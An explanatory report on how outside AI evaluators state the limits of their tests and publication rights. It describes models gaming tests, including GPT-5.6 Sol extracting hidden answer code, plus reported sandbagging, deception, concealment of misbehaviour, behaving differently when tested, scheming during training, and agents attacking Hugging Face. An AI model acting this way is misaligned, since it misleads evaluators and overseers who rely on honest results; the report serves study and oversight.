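# How outside evaluators of AI publish their limits and their disagreements with developers

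## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what do they publish?

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI company (the developer) that tests the company's systems or assesses its claims about their safety. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. It examines the harm these models might do by helping people make weapons or break into computer networks, or by acting against the intentions of the people who run them.

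Developers also test their own models and publish much of what they find in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. A risk report sets out the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In both, the developer is assessing its own models, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for involving outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason. The company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to examine this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

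The public relies on outside evaluators to learn what AI developers keep private, but evaluators need the developers' permission to see it. This makes an evaluator's findings hard to judge unless readers know what it could not see or publish.

### Testing, reviewing and embedding

In the oldest form of outside evaluation, a developer gives the evaluator a model and the evaluator runs its own tests. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of it to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the organisation METR. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had access to the version OpenAI released. OpenAI disclosed both limits in GPT-4's system card and added that no one could judge the risks reliably until ARC ran experiments without them. METR quoted the passage in its 2024 post *Clarifying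 METR's Auditing Role*.

An external review is a critique of a developer's own report and evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic's models automated research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw material that the public did not, including a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

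In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI already speeds up research at the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this approach. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before release. Some of the worst failures may occur earlier, while the developer is still training the model or using it internally, and many risks depend as much on the monitoring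 and procedures around a model as on the model itself.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, groups outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work, some check robustness using methods the outsider chooses, and some supplement the developer's work with extra expertise or staff. The third group is worth separating from the others because an outsider who mainly helps the developer's staff may have little to tell the public.

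The term "auditing", which journalists and politicians often use for all of this work, overstates what outside evaluators do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

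### The main organisations

The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that few outside organisations can evaluate AI systems rigorously and securely. The organisations below are the most relevant to the rest of this report.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of them, in METR's own description.
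- Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation concerned with deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that investigates AI incidents and builds open tools for studying how models behave.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.
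- SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks and evaluates models for Anthropic.
- Faculty is an AI company belonging to the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic also lists among its evaluators.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and studies their safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the Commerce Department.

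The two government bodies also work by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that testing with both bodies, on frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems.

### One engagement, from invitation to release

Transluce published the terms of its pilot at OpenAI before the work began, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

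*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an OpenAI post of 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors, each with its own subject. Transluce's subject is OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require). By choosing whom to invite and what they will assess, a developer decides which questions the public will get outside answers to. The evaluator also has some influence, because it can refuse a scope it thinks is too narrow.

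Under the contract, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Such screening is reasonable to protect trade secrets, but it also lets OpenAI turn away a particular person.

Transluce's access is to run for six weeks from early December 2026. It will be able to use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Its staff may also see selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documentation, in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe enough. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce has promised to publish what it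 asks for, which requests OpenAI declines, and how any refusals affect its conclusions.

A short testing period of six weeks and limits on contact with the company's staff can both restrict what an evaluator learns. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, but much of what an embedded evaluator hopes to gain comes from talking to people. In Apollo Research's parallel pilot, OpenAI restricts those conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the fact by other means. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that term and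 a related one, which allows Apollo to say that OpenAI has declined to attest and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its public report, so its own caution is the main restraint on the wording. But it is not allowed to publish any results on internal-only models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

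Publication review is a developer's contractual chance to read and comment on a report before its release. OpenAI will see Transluce's text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can take the dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to a board committee. Transluce calls this committee independent, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation, and the published terms mention no outside arbitrator.

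When evaluators publish their findings, they can also tell readers how the evaluation was conducted. Transluce intends to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of one's own work; a plainer name is process disclosure. For example, in its finished assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without that statement, readers could not have known how much of the argument was missing.

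### The developer's summary and the evaluator's own report

An evaluator's findings may appear in the developer's system card, in a report on the evaluator's own site, or in both. The same test can look rather different in the two places because different people write the accounts.

The developer decides what to include in a system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had tested its o3 model, and that it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The resulting account need not be flattering, and OpenAI was frank in the GPT-4 card about how little ARC's tests could settle. But ARC had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it would have had no right to publish this information itself if OpenAI had left it out.

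An evaluator that publishes on its own site chooses what to emphasise. The summary of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a sentence in which METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low and adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer summarising that review could accurately report only the agreement. The evaluator also has room to explain how it reached its conclusions. METR published its review of the February report in an original and an updated version, with an appendix on how the two differed.

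OpenAI thinks frontier assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, the tools and surrounding software it had, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the result. A paragraph in a system card is hardly long enough to cover all of this. Even when a report appears on the evaluator's own site, the developer has usually read it first and may have removed things from it.

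### From informal pilots to the pledges of September 2026

In its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude, although readers had come to think it had. It described its work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations, done without the access that a proper evaluation needs, and said that nobody had formally expected the findings to influence a decision to deploy.

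On 28 October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by AI systems. The next month METR (2025) announced a programme of periodic assessments covering the whole frontier industry. For the first assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public text.

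A security incident led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise publicly to embed outside evaluators. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR took part in the investigation. In September, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September with a similar pledge of "employee-like access".

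The White House accord came on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted six companies as signatories. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the accord's voluntary standards. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is a much looser commitment than giving evaluators employee-level access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

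The difference in wording soon mattered. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI's programme of 16 November was narrower, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly satisfied the accord but did not meet Altman's pledge, which seems the right reading of the two texts.

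### Why voluntary access may soften a report

Whatever laws may add, the engagements described here depend on the developer's consent. An evaluator that has just criticised a company's model needs that company's agreement to see the next one. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating that assessment with OpenAI while it writes up its pilot assessment of the company.

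This can have an effect even if OpenAI makes no threats and the evaluator takes no fee, because an evaluator that loses access can no longer study the systems. Competition adds to the pressure, since a developer that finds one evaluator tiresome can look for another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race in September 2026 to become the accepted third-party evaluators, with consultancies and start-ups among the candidates. Henry Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good, but "only based on their goodwill".

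Such softening would seldom involve a false statement. An evaluator might move a disagreement from the summary to an appendix, or describe a gap in the evidence as future work. It might also avoid asking for access that it expects the developer to refuse, so that it has no refusals to publish even if it has promised to publish them. Outsiders could not easily detect any of this.

But a developer invites outsiders partly for their credibility, and an evaluator that never finds fault has little. A company that has publicly pledged to admit evaluators would also do itself some harm by dropping one after a critical report. METR's behaviour in November 2026 is at least consistent with this. Although Anthropic could end METR's access, METR published on the same day its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and its statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the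 best evidence.

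## How do evaluators state the limits of their own tests?

A limitation is a fact about access, time, method or information that weakens the conclusions a finding can support. Every test of an AI system has them, and readers need to know which kind of error each one leads to. Some lead to false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has, and others to false positives, where the evaluator credits the model with an ability it lacks. False negatives are usually worse for safety, because a developer may rely on one when deciding to release a model.

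### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI summarised in the model's system card, is a useful example because METR stated what had to be true for its conclusion to hold. METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, and tentatively concluded that it was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or sustain itself independently of humans ("rogue replication"). METR expected this to remain true through further development, up to an improvement about as large as that from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5.

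The main measurement was the model's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of software tasks, then fits a curve to the model's success rate at each length. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for o3. Broken tasks can make the score too low, so METR also checked the failures by hand. It found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and that METR was confident were beyond the model's ability.

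METR could not use test scores to rule out that the model was hiding something, or that OpenAI knew how to get much better performance from it. It therefore listed three assumptions and asked OpenAI for assurances about each.

- Training had not taught the model to hide relevant information or otherwise make the results misleading. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
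- The model was not much better than existing models at sabotaging research or at sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. OpenAI said that METR's measurements fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI said it had no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance.

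METR said this background gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-deployment evaluations. But the assurances came from OpenAI, the company whose model was being tested. In its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a similar list and said it was assuming the statements were true without having independently verified them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) had argued that regulators should make developers identify and justify the assumptions behind evaluations, and that many of these assumptions cannot yet be justified well. METR identified its assumptions but relied largely on OpenAI's word to justify them. If an assurance were wrong, the evaluation would probably understate the risk, and METR could not say by how much.

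### Version, access and time

A scope statement identifies the system, version, risks and dates that a report's findings cover. The version matters because developers keep changing a model until its release, and sometimes after. For example, METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which it confirmed as the final one on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. Unless METR says otherwise, the results in its report date from after that warning, and METR had a preliminary draft ready for OpenAI on 14 November. METR describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks, but the log shows that the testing behind those results took much less time.

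Time and access are hard to compare between reports because evaluators describe them in different ways. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells the evaluator | Time |
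|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read the answers and the reasoning, use earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training, switch safety filters off | Assertions about its internal test results, topics covered in training, the safeguards in place | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on its own data, change how the model picks its words, see the probability of each word | Detailed descriptions of its test methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
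| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal states, fine-tune towards an objective of its own | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

An evaluator at AL1 can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not otherwise show, and access to the model's internal states may help detect sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access cannot make up for another. For example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find by prompting, even when the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

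Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and may find only obvious problems. More time also reduces false positives, because evaluators can rerun surprising results. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or 15 business days, which is less than AL1 requires, though the access OpenAI describes otherwise looks like AL1. Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted AL3's access to internal states on a closed model. They based the levels on public information, so developers may privately grant more access.

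Some evaluators get no access to a model before release, so they have no report in which to state that limitation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Readers could learn that AISI had not tested the model only from the press or from the developer.

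### Effort, and a contrast from the UK institute

"Elicitation" is evaluators' term for trying to draw out the most a model can do. It covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and harness (the software that lets a model act over many steps). Too little elicitation causes false negatives.

AISI stated the limits of its test differently from METR when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could "at least" attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulation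 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI's test had two limitations with opposite effects. It had no defenders, which made success easier than it would be in a real network. It also capped the model at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which made success harder than it might be for a well-funded attacker, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. AISI accounted for both limitations by writing "at least" and "weakly defended" into its conclusion. METR needed assurances about hidden abilities because it was arguing that a model could not do something, but AISI needed none because it had watched the model succeed.

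The model failed to finish AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

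OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the token budget. It cites AISI tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by as much as 59%. METR, by contrast, let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use 32 million tokens per attempt and found little benefit beyond 5 million. Both evaluators published how performance changed with the budget. Without this information, readers could not tell that the caveat that a model might do better with more computing power is important in AISI's report but minor in METR's.

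### When a model never succeeds

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. It would be wrong to report that the model cannot do the task. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

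(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If the true success rate were above 5.8%, such a run of failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The evaluator can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than that, but cannot rule out a lower one.

The calculation concerns the model in this particular set-up. Suppose a weak harness spoils half of the attempts that would have succeeded with better tools. The success rate that the evaluator can observe is then only half the true rate. Since the observable rate may be as high as 5.8%, the true rate may be as high as 5.8% ÷ 0.5, or about 11.6%. Someone who could make ten attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 71% of the time. A report might word the finding like this:

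> The model failed all 50 attempts. At 95% confidence, its success rate in this set-up is below 5.8% per attempt. Trials with better tools on similar tasks suggest that a skilled user would succeed about twice as often, which raises the bound to about 11.6%, though this adjustment is rough. These results do not show that a user who can try repeatedly would fail.

More attempts reduce uncertainty from chance, but they don't fix flaws in the test set-up. After 500 straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%. If the harness prevents every success, though, the model's true success rate could be anything.

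In OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, its ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one simulated attack, and OpenAI reported the attack as unsolved. When OpenAI later ran 30 trials, the agent succeeded once. The two results are compatible, since 16 failures leave an upper bound of about 17% on the agent's success rate.

### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Both would be false negatives, and repeating the same test would not expose them.

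In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, a monitor based on another OpenAI model checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But when METR's staff read some of the reasoning, they saw that GPT-5 sometimes considered that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR believed that strategically faking results without being detected was probably well beyond current models, though it had taken no rigorous countermeasures. It expected to need much stronger methods, perhaps including fine-tuning, as models came closer to dangerous levels of ability.

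Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception and found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of the evaluation, and it showed less awareness of being evaluated in the runs where it acted covertly. Apollo concluded that it was hard to tell whether a model was not inclined to deceive or was behaving well to pass the test.

The later model GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when Apollo had given it a reason to sandbag. Apollo's review of its reasoning found at least moderate signs of awareness of being tested in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Reporting only the correct answers would make the evidence look stronger than it is, so it is useful to also report how often awareness appeared, in which conditions, and whether behaviour changed with it.

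These facts come mostly from reading the model's reasoning, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes about sandbagging in particular, so they also depend on how reliable the reader is. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial sandbagging examples in an earlier test. The monitor checked 51 transcripts and flagged seven, all of which METR judged to be false alarms. By the same calculation as in the previous example, finding no real cases in 51 transcripts gives an upper bound of about 5.7% on the rate of sandbagging, and dividing by 0.79 to account for cases the monitor would miss raises it to about 7%. This assumes that real sandbagging is as easy to spot as the artificial kind, and METR drew no confident conclusion from so small a sample.

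### How long a finding lasts, and what comes before it

A finding about one version of a model can go out of date quickly, as AISI's second test of Mythos Preview showed. In October 2024 AISI listed events that might call for new tests, such as a major update, a new tool connected to the model, or outside research that gives users a way to get more from it. If an evaluation report named such events, readers would know when to stop relying on it.

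METR limited its finding to a set period. It projected the time horizon of OpenAI's models six months beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to April 2026, and arrived at a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. To allow for other ways of doing the projection, it used an upper bound of 20 hours, which it considered too low to pose the dangers it was studying. The forecast assumed no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR also acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

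Tests of a finished model may also come too late. METR observed that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI could use the model internally, and thieves could steal it, before release. Apollo Research raises the same concern about timing in its case for embedded assessment, arguing that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

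Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evidence of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, may disappear before training ends. Testers can miss a scheming model if it is careful about when it misbehaves and they cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Such a model may have been clumsier, or its reasoning easier to understand, earlier in training. Developers could also accidentally train away the visible signs. If they add data to correct bad behaviour each time they see it, they may eventually select for a model that only looks good.

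Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. It is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely. It also concedes that scheming might be undetectable throughout, and that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. Apollo plans to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument about timing is stronger, since the Hugging Face attack is an actual case and no one has yet caught a model that schemed early in training and then hid it. An honest evaluator that saw only the final version would say that its findings do not cover internal use before that date or behaviour that training hid.

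### GPT-5.6 Sol, where the measurement failed

METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. The obstacle this time was cheating, as the model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

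METR normally counts cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR wrote that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement".

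It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and that its abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. But it said that these conclusions rested on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is much better than printing 11.3 hours with a footnote about cheating, because readers can see that the main test no longer supports the conclusions and that they now depend more on the developer's own figures.

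METR's comments on alignment are more debatable. Its evaluation focused on the model's abilities, but METR also learned of overt misbehaviour, including attempts to conceal it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, since it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. But catching clumsy misbehaviour is rather weak evidence that a company would catch more careful attempts. METR partly concedes this, saying that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to evade detection, and that outsiders cannot rule this out without deep access to internal systems. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had to approve the post.

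### Do long lists of caveats help the reader?

A sceptic might say that these caveats mainly protect the evaluator. If the model later proves dangerous, the evaluator can point to the caveat that covered the possibility, even though readers who saw twenty caveats couldn't tell which to worry about. Checklists could make this worse. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposed a template, based on 28 earlier works, that covers six kinds of information about an evaluation as well as its limitations, assumptions and justifications. The Canadian government department ISED, in its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks for enough context about a test to let readers judge how broadly its results apply. Both are sensible, but an evaluator could fill in every heading and still leave readers unable to tell a fatal weakness from a routine one.

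The objection is right about caveats that would be true of any test. In September 2026 OpenAI added to the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the change log includes the statement that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Readers learn nothing about GPT-6 Astra from this statement alone, and it becomes useful only with the particular failures and signs of test awareness that OpenAI tells them to consider alongside it. A warning that the model may have cheated is no better, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

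A caveat belongs beside the conclusion if it could change that conclusion, which evaluators can check by redoing the analysis under the unfavourable assumption. METR's treatment of cheating shows how much the importance of a caveat can vary. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. This did not change METR's conclusion, so a caveat about cheating would have been a detail in that report. For GPT-5.4, the time horizon rose from about 6 hours to about 13. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270, which would have made the same caveat the most important fact in the report.

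Caveats that are minor individually can also matter in combination. METR reran the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max analysis with cheating counted as success and seven faulty tasks removed. The time-horizon estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, and the top of its interval to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this far from concerning, which is fair for the model as it stood. The six-month forecast is less secure. At the slower of METR's two trends, a doubling every seven months, 17.4 hours would grow to more than 30 in that period, well past the 20-hour bound. That is an extreme combination of assumptions, but it affects the forecast, which readers would rely on for longer than the rest of the report.

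Caveats are hardest to rank when the evaluator cannot quantify them. METR could calculate the effect of cheating, faulty tasks and a larger token budget, but not the effect of a false assurance from OpenAI. If training had in fact taught the model to hide its reasoning, METR's search for sandbagging would be of very little use. An evaluator can still say which assurance its conclusion depends on most, and which of the developer's records an outsider would need to check it.

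## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

An evaluator may know which of a developer's assurances its conclusion depends on but have no right to publish that information. The contract that gives an evaluator access to a company usually also covers what the evaluator may publish. The developer's rights can range from commenting on a draft to blocking the report. The contract can also give the evaluator rights, mostly to tell readers what the developer did.

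### From comment to veto

A developer has the least power over a publication when it can only comment on a draft. It points out errors, and the evaluator decides what to change. METR gave the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 only this much say over the public text. It sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date, told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

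Developers' comments can change how a report presents its findings as well as its facts. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face after spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the two organisations acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. Edits for clarity can help readers, but those who see only the final version cannot tell whether a change of emphasis corrected an exaggeration or obscured a finding.

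A developer may also be able to delay a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If an evaluator has found a way round a model's safeguards, everyone is safer if the company closes it first. But a delay with no end date is a veto in practice, and even a short delay can make a report stale. AISI's first result on Mythos Preview and industrial control equipment was out of date within a month. A contract can prevent an open-ended delay by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish, even if the developer has not fixed the fault.

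A redaction right lets the developer remove specified information without controlling the conclusions. The evaluator may be free to publish everything the developer does not strike out, or it may need the developer's approval to publish any non-public information. The second arrangement gives the developer more power, because it can keep non-public information out of the report by doing nothing. METR accepted this arrangement for the Frontier Risk Report.

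A veto lets the developer block publication entirely. OpenAI had one over METR's GPT-5 report in 2025, because its communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR explained that approval was required because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. In exchange for that information, METR gave up final control over its own report. A veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, since an evaluator that needs a company's approval will tend to write a report that the company can approve.

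METR does not need anyone's permission to report on a model it can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its work on GPT-5 a "partnership" and its work on the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement". When the company is not involved, however, METR has no developer to answer its questions about training or internal tests.

### What the evaluator may say in return

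An evaluator that accepts redactions can ask for the right to include a redaction summary in its report, which is a statement of whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR wrote at the top of the Frontier Risk Report that, except where it noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

The effect of redactions on an evaluator's conclusions matters more than their number, since a single cut may remove the main evidence while forty may remove only the code names of internal tools. But someone has to decide which cuts are important. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this a subjective judgement. It added that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims,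 and that it had not noted these cuts individually.

OpenAI's outside evaluators can discuss its restrictions under different terms. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. Apollo Research has a broader right under the terms Mowshowitz quotes. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

An invented case shows why the addition is useful. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's monitoring would catch most attempts at sabotage, because it caught 45 of 50 attempts in an internal exercise. The company then removes the figures. The evaluator has seen them, so its conclusion stays the same, and it could truthfully write that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. Readers, however, have lost their only reason to believe it. A better summary would be:

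> The developer removed three passages. Two named internal tools and do not affect our conclusions. The third gave the results of the exercise that is the main basis for our conclusion about monitoring. We have seen these results and stand by the conclusion, but readers cannot check it from this report.

A redaction summary covers only what the evaluator saw but could not publish, while process disclosure also covers what the evaluator never saw, such as records the developer refused to hand over. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes both. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report, discussed the redactions Anthropic made for the public version, and described the review process in an appendix.

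OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research disclose information about the assessment process, which Apollo calls an "essential part" of its pilot. Apollo used this right within three weeks of announcing the project. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

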